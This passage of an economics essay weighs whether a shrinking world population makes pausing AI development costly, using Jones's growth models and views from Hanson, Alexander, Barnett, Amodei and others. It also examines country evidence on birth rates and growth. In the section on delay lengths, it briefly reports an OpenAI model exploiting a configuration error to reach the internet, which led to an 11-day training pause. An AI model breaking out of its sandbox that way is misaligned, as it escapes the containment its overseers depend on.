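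The date of the peak and the speed of the decline matter even more. Hanson says that more careful analysis couldn't change his answer by much and that people should expect at most a century's worth of further innovation. But if the population peaks around 2080 and then halves every 160 years, as in IIASA's central scenario, his formula gives about 125 years' worth. His limit of a century therefore depends on the lower population projections.

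Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to achieve human-level AI by the deadline, and that policies to slow AI will make it harder. He has the same worry about longer lifespans, artificial wombs and anything else that might end the decline, because people would need to develop the technology and bring down its cost before innovation stops. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, he describes a decline lasting several centuries as his default expectation and human-level AI before then as one of the "off chances". When readers asked him in a 2026 Overcoming Bias discussion whether he now expected such AI sooner, he replied that he had said nothing about timescales.

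The argument depends heavily on his pessimism about AI. Someone who thinks AI needs only another ten years' worth of innovation can accept every number in the tables and still not worry about a deadline.

### The argument step by step

Put as generally as possible, the case against delay runs as follows.

1. Fertility will stay below replacement, so the world's population will peak within decades and then shrink for a long time.
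2. Without AI, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of people, or on the size of an economy that shrinks along with them.
3. Without AI, then, growth in living standards will fade towards zero and stay there for as long as the population keeps shrinking.
4. Sufficiently capable AI could do research in place of people, and its numbers wouldn't depend on births.
5. Building such AI takes further ideas, which people have to find while there are still enough of them looking.
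6. A deliberate delay uses up some of the time in which they can find them.

On this argument, delay risks lasting stagnation as well as a later start for AI. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, explained the claim that machines escape the limit on people in GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, a webinar about AI and the Empty Planet. An economy makes machines out of its own output, so higher output lets it build more machines, which raise output again, but it can't add workers in this way.

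Charles Jones does not make this argument himself. His warning about waiting too long is about birth rates, so applying it to AI extends it. His ceiling on knowledge applies to AI more easily, because it limits what a shrinking population can ever discover, including how to build AI.

### Delay that costs more, lasts longer or never ends

People who say that population decline makes delay worse can mean three different things, and the evidence needed for each differs a good deal.

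The mildest claim is that delaying AI by a year means giving up more growth if growth without AI would be slow. It assumes only that AI would raise growth and that a shrinking population lowers it, and it doesn't depend on how hard AI is to build. The claim is probably true, but the effect is small in Jones's semi-endogenous model. After the population has fallen by 1 percent a year for fifty years, growth is only about a tenth of a percentage point lower than with a constant population. Almost all of the loss from waiting is therefore whatever growth AI itself would bring.

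A stronger claim is that delay postpones AI by more than the length of the delay, because fewer people will be around to finish the work. This holds only if AI is far enough off that much of the remaining research would happen after the population peaks. Under Hanson's assumptions, a technology that needs 50 years' worth of innovation arrives after 63 calendar years, and one that needs 60 years' worth arrives after 100. The additional ten years' worth of innovation therefore takes 37 years in a shrinking economy, compared with ten in a growing one. A ten-year pause might not set AI back by ten years' worth of work, however, because other research would continue.

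The strongest claim is that delay could mean nobody ever builds AI. In the growth models, this is possible only if the population shrinks. Suppose that AI requires twice the knowledge that exists when the decline begins. In Jones's semi-endogenous examples, a constant population eventually reaches that level, but one that shrinks by 1 percent a year never does, because its knowledge levels off too soon. A delay could then prevent AI permanently, but only if AI required nearly all the knowledge that the declining population could reach. If AI required only a little more knowledge than people already have, delay might postpone it but could not prevent it in this way.

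AI might also never arrive for political reasons, if a pause meant to be temporary became permanent. In the 2026 discussion, Hanson gave nuclear energy as the classic example of a technology that societies blocked indefinitely. A reader replied that the United States has 94 operating reactors and China 63, and Hanson answered that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger. Another reader pointed out that such comparisons depend on some places blocking a technology while others go ahead. Under a worldwide pause on AI, no place would go ahead and show the others what they were missing.

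A permanent ban could happen even with a growing population, but population decline might make the world less able to recover from the mistake the longer the ban lasted. At least one writer who is otherwise open to pausing has worried about this combination.

### Who argues from population and who from growth

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised that worry in 2023. In September of that year, the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who worry about risks from AI, hosted a series of posts on whether to pause AI (EA Forum, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*). Alexander reviewed the series in *Pause For Thought*. The participants mostly had in mind a ban on training models above a certain size, with smaller models still allowed.

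Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. But he thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50 percent chance of being dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years. He considered engineered pandemics the most likely cause. If there was no such pandemic, he expected decline from a mixture of causes, including technological and economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and "fertility collapse". He normally ignored these dangers because he expected new technology to overtake them, and a ban on AI would take away that reassurance.

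The two percentages are personal guesses, and Alexander did not conclude from them that the world should hurry. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds of AI going well without adding much to the risk of collapse. He was also somewhat reassured by a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI in 2040. Even with drastic limits on computing power, he couldn't push the date past 2070.

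Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, had argued against an indefinite pause. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, and thought that a lasting ban on AI would need increasingly harsh international enforcement. Alexander replied that a pause of several decades seemed unlikely but that he couldn't rule it out. He suggested that regulation might slow progress in computer hardware and algorithms so much that AI never became cheap enough to escape control before civilisation lost its ability to advance technology. This is the strongest version of the argument, and in it social decay largely takes the place that population decline has in Hanson's version.

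Barnett was unconvinced by Alexander's forecast of political decline and collapsing fertility, and told him it seemed hardly less crazy than the prediction that governments would try to ban AI worldwide. His own case against pausing AI rests on economic growth. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more. If they are right, AI will eventually drive nearly all improvement in living standards, and stopping it will be like stopping technology as a whole. Barnett compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880. This argument doesn't require the population to fall, so it supports the claim that delay is costly but not the claim that AI might become impossible to build. The comparison with electricity is also weaker if people could keep adapting existing AI to new uses during a pause, because some of the growth would come anyway.

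In April 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on AI development, J.T. Young made a case for AI in RealClearMarkets that centers on population. He is concerned with the number of workers, not researchers. He cites projections by the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, that the number of Americans aged 25 to 64 for each one aged 65 or over will fall from 2.8 in 2025 to 2.2 in 2055. He hopes that AI will raise productivity enough to make up the difference. The shift lowers the share of people aged 25 to 64 among adults over 25 from about 74 to 69 percent, so offsetting it would take about a quarter of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year. That is significant when growth is slow, but other sources of productivity could cover it, and the shift is no reason to think that AI must arrive by a certain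 date.

The economics writer Noah Smith takes the loss of researchers more seriously. In Noahpinion's *Let's save the human species!*, published in 2026, he cites Jones to show why rising productivity can't simply make up for falling numbers, and adds that ageing workforces tend to have slower productivity growth. But he doesn't conclude that the world should hurry to build AI. He writes that nobody knows whether AI will be able to replace human labour, and that it would be foolish to rely entirely on that. Complete replacement might also leave many people without an income. He proposes a research centre, with a budget in the billions of dollars, to find out how to raise fertility.

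In December, Smith (2026) connected ageing with AI in *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came*. He describes walking in 2023 through a Tokyo neighbourhood that had been full of young people when he first lived in Japan, and finding it full of grey-haired people. By then, Japan had five million fewer people in their twenties than when he arrived. The title and subtitle, "We had to roll the dice one more time," suggest that Smith now sees AI as a gamble that decline made necessary. This is a weaker position than Hanson's because it sets no deadline for the gamble.

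## The reply that a short delay changes little

Someone can accept Jones's result, and even Hanson's claim that innovation has a deadline, and still see no need to hurry. The world's population will probably keep growing for three to six decades and then probably shrink by 1 percent a year or less. The delays that AI companies have made, or that their leaders have asked for, last between a few days and about two years. Even if the population were already shrinking by 1 percent a year, it would fall by only about 2 percent during a two-year delay.

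The supply of young researchers is a harder case, because the number of people reaching research age will start to fall around 2040, before the total does. But a ten-year delay that began in 2027 would be over by then.

### How long the delays are

In 2023, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The laboratories carried on. In 2026, two of them did stop some work, but for much shorter periods. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model in August for a little more than two weeks. In September it suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them exploited a configuration error to reach the internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model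 training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed on October 1, after a security overhaul (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American laboratories are usually within months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

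Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei would like a law to set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

Amodei hopes to gain more time than these measures would give him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Under his proposal, training and research would continue, but more slowly.

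Other people want a delay without a fixed end. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, speaks for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and he wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. The aim would be to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues for stopping outright. He calculates that if AI that Anthropic can no longer stop is six model generations away, the 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

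OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people, may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety measures grows, but NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives no dates. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it. In his 2023 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a "regulatory pause", which would last until society had finished preparing for AI, whether that took two years or fifty.

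Lifland and Häggström argue for slowing down because of the danger of losing control of AI, and population decline plays no part in their reasons. Amodei doesn't cite it either when he rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are the risk that authoritarian states would build AI first, AI's benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. Alexander is unusual in having combined sympathy for short pauses with worry about collapsing fertility. The demographic case against delay has therefore gone largely unanswered by the people it is aimed at, and the answer has to come from the growth models.

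### The income lost while waiting

Jones does not work out what a delay to AI would cost, but his equations make it possible. None of the following figures are his. They use the semi-endogenous model with λ at 1, γ at 1/3 and initial growth of 1 percent, and they assume that AI adds nothing to research during the delay. That leaves the loss that comes from a shrinking population alone, which is the gap between

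(1 + (g/(γη)) × (1 − e^(−ηt)))^γ

and the income that a constant population would reach over the same period,

(1 + (g/γ) × t)^γ

The last column of the table drops the assumption that ideas get harder to find, and uses the fully endogenous model instead.

| Years after the decline begins | Income loss, 1% decline | Income loss, 0.5% decline | Income loss, 1% decline, ideas no harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
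| 2 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 4.5% | 2.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 5.6% | 31% |

The losses start small because the population barely changes in the early years. Over short periods they grow roughly with the square of time, so a delay ten times as long causes losses up to a hundred times as large. For the same reason, the choice of model hardly matters for a ten-year delay but matters a good deal for a century-long one.

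The losses in the table begin only when the population starts to shrink. A delay in the late 2020s would come before then, while the population is still growing.

If AI would raise growth by just one percentage point, ten years without it would leave incomes nearly 10 percent lower, about 25 times the loss from the shrinking population. The table therefore does not show that a delay would have little effect on incomes. The calculation does not weaken Matthew Barnett's objection to a pause, which rests on the growth AI would bring, but it does show that population decline adds little to the loss from waiting.

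### How much of the remaining research a delay uses up

The argument for a deadline concerns whether AI can be built at all, so it should be judged by research effort rather than income. In the semi-endogenous model, A^β rises in proportion to the total research effort to date, so a technology that needs a given level of knowledge needs a fixed amount of further effort.

A population that shrinks for ever has only 1/(λη) years' worth of effort left at the starting rate, or a hundred years' worth with λ at 1 and η at 1 percent. The share that falls within the first T years is

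1 − e^(−ληT)

Suppose a delay wastes all the research done while it lasts. People can then still build AI only if what it needs is less than what remains afterwards. If AI would have taken t years without the delay, it needs a share 1 − e^(−ληt) of the total, and the delay leaves a share e^(−ληT). AI therefore stays within reach as long as

e^(−ληt) + e^(−ληT) > 1

The table applies both formulas to delays of different lengths, starting on the day the decline begins.

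| Delay | Share of remaining effort used up | AI is lost only if it would otherwise have taken more than |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September 2026) | 0.03% | 810 years |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's pretraining) | 0.1% | 680 years |
| 2 years (the upper end of Amodei's hope) | 2.0% | 390 years |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 235 years |
| 20 years | 18% | 170 years |
| 50 years | 39% | 93 years |
| 100 years | 63% | 46 years |

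A ten-year delay leaves about 90 of the hundred years' worth of research effort. AI that needs 40 years' worth is still possible after the delay, but AI that needs 95 is not. Even without a delay, though, AI that needs 95 years' worth would have arrived only after three centuries of decline, and hardly anyone alive was counting on that. A short delay makes the difference between AI and no AI only in the narrow range of cases where AI needs nearly all of the available effort.

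The deadline is hard to use as an argument against a short pause. If AI is close, a few years' delay cannot put it out of reach. If AI is so far off that a few years might, there is much less reason to pause now, and most people calling for a pause would agree. Amodei, for instance, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. A short pause would be fatal only if AI were dangerous enough to stop today and yet still needed nearly everything a shrinking humanity will ever discover, which is hard to believe. A later section examines how close AI is to doing research by itself.

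A delay can still postpone AI by more than its own length. A ten-year delay makes AI about 11 years late if it needs ten more years' worth of effort when the decline begins, and about 21 years late if it needs 50 years' worth. For moderate delays, this is the strongest claim in the demographic argument, although it too is weak if little work remains.

The figures probably overstate the effect, partly because they count only from the population peak. A commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias suggested including the years before the peak, and estimated the total as those years plus twice the population's halving time. With 30 years until the peak and a halving time of 60 years, he got 150 years' worth of innovation at today's rate. The exact multiple is 1.44 rather than 2, which lowers the total to about 117 years' worth. A ten-year delay starting now would use up 8.5 percent of that.

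The figures also count all research during the delay as lost. During a pause on training large models, people could still work on computer chips, mathematics, energy and smaller models, and much of that would shorten the work that remained. The model built by Lifland's group puts the delay caused by Anthropic's six-week wait before pretraining at a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

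The waiting periods have larger effects because they apply to one model after another. On the generous assumption that a rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Waits of 14 days throughout would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Still, if these estimates are right to within a factor of ten, such measures will be over before demography can affect them.

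A delay uses up even less of the remaining research effort if population declines more slowly. At 0.5 percent a year, a ten-year delay uses up 4.9 percent, and at the 0.4 percent of IIASA's central scenario it uses up 3.9 percent. A decline of 2 percent a year would raise the figure to 18 percent, but that would require sustained world fertility close to one child per woman, well below any projection that demographers treat as central.

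### How far away Jones's threshold is

Jones's model has one deadline, which applies to births rather than AI. After that point, his planner still wants more births than families choose, but no longer enough to keep growth going. The deadline is relevant to delaying AI because a world that went without AI for a long time might want to restore growth through higher birth rates.

The threshold is a value of x, Jones's measure of knowledge per person, which rises as TFP growth slows. If the population shrinks at η, the time x takes to get from x₀ to x₁ is

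t = ln[(β + ληx₁) ÷ (β + ληx₀)] ÷ (λη)

With Jones's parameters, the economy reaches the threshold of x = 1,020 about 240 years after the population begins to fall if TFP growth starts at 1 percent, where x is 100. It takes 261 years if growth starts at 2 percent, and 200 if growth has already slowed to 0.5 percent. If the population peaks between the 2050s and the 2080s, the economy would reach the threshold in the second half of the twenty-third century at the earliest.

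A delay to AI barely moves the economy along this path. x rises from 100 to 105 over two years and to 124 over ten. Most of that rise is unrelated to births. Because ideas get harder to find, x would reach 120 in ten years even with a constant population.

When Jones tried other plausible parameter values, TFP growth at the threshold was typically very low. A higher γ lowers it further, which gives the planner more time.

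### A ban with no end date

A permanent ban looks serious under the same equations that make a short delay look harmless. As T grows, the share of effort used up approaches 100 percent. If the world never builds AI and its population never stops shrinking, almost everything the demographic argument warns of happens, and income levels off at Jones's ceiling, which is 1.6 times its level when the decline began if λ is 1 and γ is 1/3.

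Between these two cases lies a ban that lasts a long time and then ends. If AI needs E years' worth of effort at the peak population, people can lift the ban and still succeed as long as it has lasted less than

ln(1 ÷ (ληE)) ÷ (λη)

years from the start of the decline. With a decline of 1 percent a year, that is about 300 years if AI needs five more years' worth of effort, 230 years if it needs ten and 69 years if it needs fifty. A ban of several decades would therefore be reversible if AI is fairly near, at least while people keep the knowledge they have. A later section takes up whether they would.

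Whether a delay has a credible end therefore matters more than whether it lasts one year or five. Amodei has said little about this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still say no, and wants him to explain why his other objections are enough on their own. Anyone who answered yes would have to address the demographic argument in full, because an indefinite pause could outlast the researchers who could have ended it.

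### Whether temporary pauses become permanent

The strongest objection to these reassuring figures is that a short pause may be extended. Governments and companies could announce a two-year delay and then renew it because AI still looked dangerous and nobody wanted to be responsible for allowing a disaster. Any estimate of the harm from a short pause should therefore include some chance of a very long one.

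People who make this objection have examples. Nuclear powers stopped testing weapons above ground in 1958, and the 1963 Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty made the ban on such tests lasting. Many countries prohibit human cloning and editing genes that children would inherit, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift these bans.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing ended in 1961, two years before the treaty, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The treaty left underground tests legal, so both countries went on developing weapons. Other moratoria have ended quickly, such as the one biologists agreed to in 1974 on certain experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. Most of those experiments resumed the following year under new safety rules. A list of only the bans that lasted doesn't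 show how often pauses become permanent.

Human cloning also differs from AI in that few companies lose much money by leaving it alone. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record when it announced its six-week delay. Powerful companies with that much to gain will press to end any pause.

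The few AI pauses so far support the same conclusion. Both of OpenAI's ended within about two weeks, and the second may have ended too early. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Anthropic's delay will be a slightly better test, because Amodei has said he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

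Two voluntary pauses are little evidence of what a government would do, though. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a strong reason to start again. A treaty that bound everyone would remove that reason and give officials the job of keeping the ban in place. Pauses under such a treaty are therefore the most likely to last, but nobody has tried one yet.

Long delays are also the hardest to bring about. Lifland expects that slowing down for many years would require an agreement with China, because America's lead is far shorter than that. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary from September 2026, describes how both governments responded to Amodei's first essay. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The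 two countries have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than a joint ban.

If a worldwide two-year pause had a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, that chance would matter far more than the 2 percent of research effort lost during the pause. Losing 2 percent would prevent AI only if developing it required nearly all the remaining effort. But the risk of permanence is political and would exist even if the population were growing. A shrinking population adds a limit on how long people have to reverse the decision. On the figures above, that limit is at least several decades away, and probably more than a century, unless AI needs a great deal more research.

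The design of a delay can change the odds as well. A ban that lapses unless legislators renew it is easier to end than one that lasts until experts are confident. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, but the wait applies separately to each model, so it slows progress without stopping it. If the agency raised the wait to a year and this held up each of Häggström's six generations in turn, the delays would total six years, or just under 6 percent of the effort left at the start of a 1 percent annual decline.

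## Does the flow of new ideas follow the number of people?

Every estimate so far of the cost of delay has relied on Jones's assumption that fewer people find fewer ideas. Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find as fast as he assumes. Others point to countries where birth rates were low and incomes then grew faster than elsewhere.

If ideas get harder to find more slowly than Jones assumes, his ceiling on income is higher but remains. For instance, lowering β from 3 to 1.5 raises the ceiling from 1.6 to 1.8 times starting income when initial growth and population decline are both 1 percent a year. The ceiling would disappear only if research effort kept up while the population fell, or if discovery stopped depending on the number of people looking for ideas.

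### How much harder ideas get to find

Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates Jones uses, defined research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the number of researchers working on it. They counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so the count also reflects spending on laboratories and equipment. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as many researchers as at the start, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year.

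For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth had slowed. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. If λ is 1 in the idea production function, research productivity falls β times as fast as knowledge grows. TFP grew by roughly 1.6 percent a year, so β is about 3 and γ is about 1/3.

The same calculation for chips gives a β of only 0.2, because chip density grew by 35 percent a year. Each doubling of density took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before, whereas each doubling of TFP takes about eight times as many. The two results are compatible, since doubling the transistors on a chip raises output far less than doubling TFP does. But the difference means that Jones needs a figure for the whole economy, where TFP growth also reflects things other than new ideas.

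Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) press this point in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed patenting by American firms over 46 years and looked separately at how research led to patents and how patents led to growth. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between patents and growth stayed fairly stable. The slowdown came from the part of firms' growth unrelated to patenting. If their findings are right, Bloom and colleagues blamed a scarcity of ideas for a slowdown that had other causes, and the true β is lower than 3. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can take out more of them for smaller advances, but Fort and colleagues found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

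Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, instead question the use of researcher counts to measure research effort. The people best suited to research tend to go into it first. As the profession expands, it takes in people with less aptitude, so the number of researchers grows faster than their combined ability. Some of the apparent fall in research productivity is therefore a fall in the average researcher's ability. This also suggests a lower β, but it makes it harder to offset a falling population by recruiting a larger share of it into research.

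### More researchers from fewer people

Research effort can grow while the population shrinks if the share of people who do research rises fast enough. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, nearly 14 percent more than four years earlier. The world's population grew by less than 5 percent over those years, so most of the increase came from a larger share of people doing research.

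The share of people who work as researchers could still rise a lot. In 2018 the world had about 1,150 researchers per million people. The United States has between 4,000 and 5,000 per million, South Korea about 9,000 and India only about 260. China had around a fifth of the world's researchers in 2018, or roughly 1,300 per million of its people. If India matched that rate, the world would gain about 1.5 million researchers, a sixth of the 2018 total.

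Jones's equations can show how much difference this makes. Suppose the population falls by 1 percent a year while the share of people in research quadruples over the first century, to roughly the American level, and then stays there. With λ at 1, β at 3 and initial growth of 1 percent, the results are as follows, as multiples of the starting level.

| | Constant research share | Share rises fourfold |
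|---|---|---|
| Research effort after 100 years | 0.37 | 1.47 |
| Income per person after 100 years | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| Ceiling on income per person | 1.6 | 2.1 |

With the higher research share, research effort takes about 140 years to fall back to its starting level. After a century, people are richer than they would be in a constant population whose research share never rose, where income reaches 1.59 times its starting level.

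The example is generous in that, at the pace of 2014 to 2018, the world would reach the American share in the 2080s. It would therefore use up much of this room before or soon after the population peaks. The extra recruits may also be less able, as Ekerdt and Wu argue. However, countries could exceed the American share, as South Korea has. A rising share doesn't remove the ceiling, but it could put off the effects of a falling population for several generations.

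Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Pensions Commission, argues in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025) that only a small fraction of people has ever produced major technological advances. In 1890 scientists knew almost nothing of nuclear physics, and by 1945 they could build atomic bombs and generate nuclear power. Only thousands of people did this work, most of them in Europe and the United States, which together had less than a tenth as many young people as the world has today.

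This is good evidence that a much smaller world could still make great discoveries, but weaker evidence that it could keep up today's rate of growth. Nuclear physics was a new field in 1890, and Bloom and colleagues' finding is about what it takes to keep improving a technology after the early gains.

Turner's other example is South Korea, where fertility fell below 1.7 in 1985 and the share of people aged 20 to 40 has dropped by a fifth since 2000. It still ranked first in Bloomberg's 2021 innovation index. It did so with an exceptionally high share of its people in research. Other countries can copy this, but South Korea can't easily raise its share much further. Turner accepts that a fertility rate of 0.8 may eventually reduce the country's capacity to innovate.

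### Countries with fewer births grew faster

The most serious evidence against the pessimists comes from *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), a working paper by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two other economists. The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, examines how countries with low birth rates have fared since 1950.

Acemoglu and colleagues used births from twenty years before the period they studied, instead of simply comparing growing populations with shrinking ones, because economic growth also affects population. Rich places attract migrants and keep people alive longer. A country's birth rate in 1950 determines how many people reach working age around 1970, and people who had children in 1950 could hardly have been responding to events after 1970. For 107 countries, the researchers compared the 1950 birth rate with growth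 between 1970 and 2020 in GDP per working-age adult, which they call GDP per worker. They held constant each country's initial income and its initial numbers of younger and older workers.

A birth rate lower by one birth per 100 people was associated with about 26 percent higher GDP per worker fifty years later, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. The United States had 1.6 fewer births per 100 people than Mexico in 1950, and the estimate accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the two countries' later growth rates. The gap in incomes opened only when the smaller generations reached working age, as one would expect if lower birth rates caused it.

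Total GDP hardly differed between countries with high and low birth rates. The low-birth-rate countries had fewer workers, but higher output per worker made up for it.

Acemoglu and colleagues repeated the analysis within the United States, using 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work. One fewer birth per 100 people in 1940 was associated with wages about 16 percent higher by 2020, after adjusting for changes in the age, sex, race and education of the workforce. Total earnings again showed no clear difference.

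Their explanation is that a shortage of young workers makes it more profitable to replace them with machines. In their model, a firm that develops technology decides how far to automate. It can't capture the whole benefit of its technology, so before the shortage it invests less than would be best for the economy. The shortage makes young workers more expensive, which pushes the firm to invest more. Output rises overall if the gain from this extra investment outweighs the loss of labour.

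Thirty years after the smaller generation starts work, the working-age population is about 16 percent smaller for each one-point fall in the birth rate. Labour receives about 60 percent of national income, so the smaller workforce alone would lower GDP by nearly 10 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues found TFP about 15 percent higher over the same period, more than enough to offset that loss. Countries with fewer births also exported a larger share of high-tech goods and shifted their patents towards computing and labour-intensive industries. The shift towards automation patents was weaker and statistically clear only in the first decade.

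Several other explanations fit the evidence poorly. Women were no more likely to work where birth rates were low. In American commuting zones, low birth rates raised the share of young adults with a degree by about two percentage points, which would add only about 1.5 percent to wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effects of a shortage of young people from those of a smaller population. Soldiers who died were mostly young men, while civilian deaths were spread across ages. In a sample of 31 countries, losing 1 percent of the population as soldiers was associated with income per person about 9 percent higher in 1985. Losing 1 percent as civilians was associated with income nearly 4 percent lower, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The sample is tiny and the war changed much else, so the results only suggest that scarce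 young workers raise income and that a smaller population in itself doesn't.

### How firm the country evidence is

Smith, the economics writer who wants a research centre on fertility, is unconvinced. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for education, urbanisation and world region together, their fifty-year estimate drops from 23 log points to 4, with a standard error of 12, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smith worries that because the effect shrinks as controls are added, controls nobody thought of might shrink it further.

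Acemoglu and colleagues reply in the paper that too little variation remains between the 107 countries once all these controls are included. That may be so, but readers still can't separate the effect of low birth rates from that of other differences between, say, Europe and Africa in 1950. The American results hold up better. With every control included, the effect on wages falls by about half but is still clearly different from zero.

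Some of the robustness checks also look faulty. Two of the five fifty-year estimates that weight countries by population match the unweighted ones to the last digit, including the standard error and the measure of fit. A whole set of supposedly unweighted commuting-zone estimates likewise matches the weighted ones. These are probably copying mistakes that a revision will fix, but for now those checks provide no additional evidence.

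The finding of "no effect on total GDP" is also imprecise. The fifty-year estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from GDP 22 percent lower to 30 percent higher for each one-point fall in the birth rate. That range includes the usual prediction that fewer workers produce less in total. The 25-year comparisons are more precise, and they show total GDP, if anything, somewhat higher where birth rates were lower.

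Smith also objects on theoretical grounds that people are customers as well as workers, and a firm buys robots only if someone will buy what the robots make. He cites an earlier paper in which Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that drug companies innovate more when their market grows. He also finds it odd that Acemoglu now credits automation with higher wages and productivity, after warning that automation can push wages down and predicting in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.53 percent to TFP over ten years. Smith grants that a researcher may get different results in different settings. The inconsistency is a reason to doubt that automation will always respond as it did in the past, but it doesn't show that the historical estimates are wrong.

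The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comments on new research for journalists, asked three economists about the paper. In *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* ("Low birth rate had no effect on economic growth"), Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig (2026) disagree about how convincing the historical analysis is. They are unsure whether the results apply to today's decline, but accept that low birth rates do not necessarily lead to economic losses.

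Acemoglu and colleagues have similar reservations. They note that ageing and population decline will be much faster in some countries, especially China, than anything in their data, and that their evidence for the mechanism is indirect. MIT adds in its summary of the paper that technology may respond differently in the age of AI.

### Why a country can do what the world cannot

Suppose the country results are entirely correct. They would still say little about Jones's model, because ideas cross borders. Let m stand for how far a country makes use of labour-saving machines, and let all countries draw on the same stock of knowledge A. Income per person in country 1 is then

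log y₁ = σ log A + log m₁

and likewise for country 2. Subtracting one from the other gives

log y₁ − log y₂ = log m₁ − log m₂

A comparison between countries can show that one automated more than another, but it can't show whether the knowledge available to both grew quickly or slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues include a term for each period that absorbs whatever all countries have in common, so it would also absorb a worldwide slowdown in ideas.

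They conclude that their results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. This is a fair objection to a model in which each country relies only on its own ideas. But Jones counts all the countries that produce ideas as one population, so his model doesn't predict that a low-birth country will fall behind its neighbours. *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, also notes that the theory doesn't predict which country will do better than another.

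Applying the country estimate to the whole world gives a strange result. The global birth rate fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. Multiplying that fall by the estimate would imply that low birth rates had made the average worker about 60 percent richer. Acemoglu and colleagues do not claim this, and their method does not support it.

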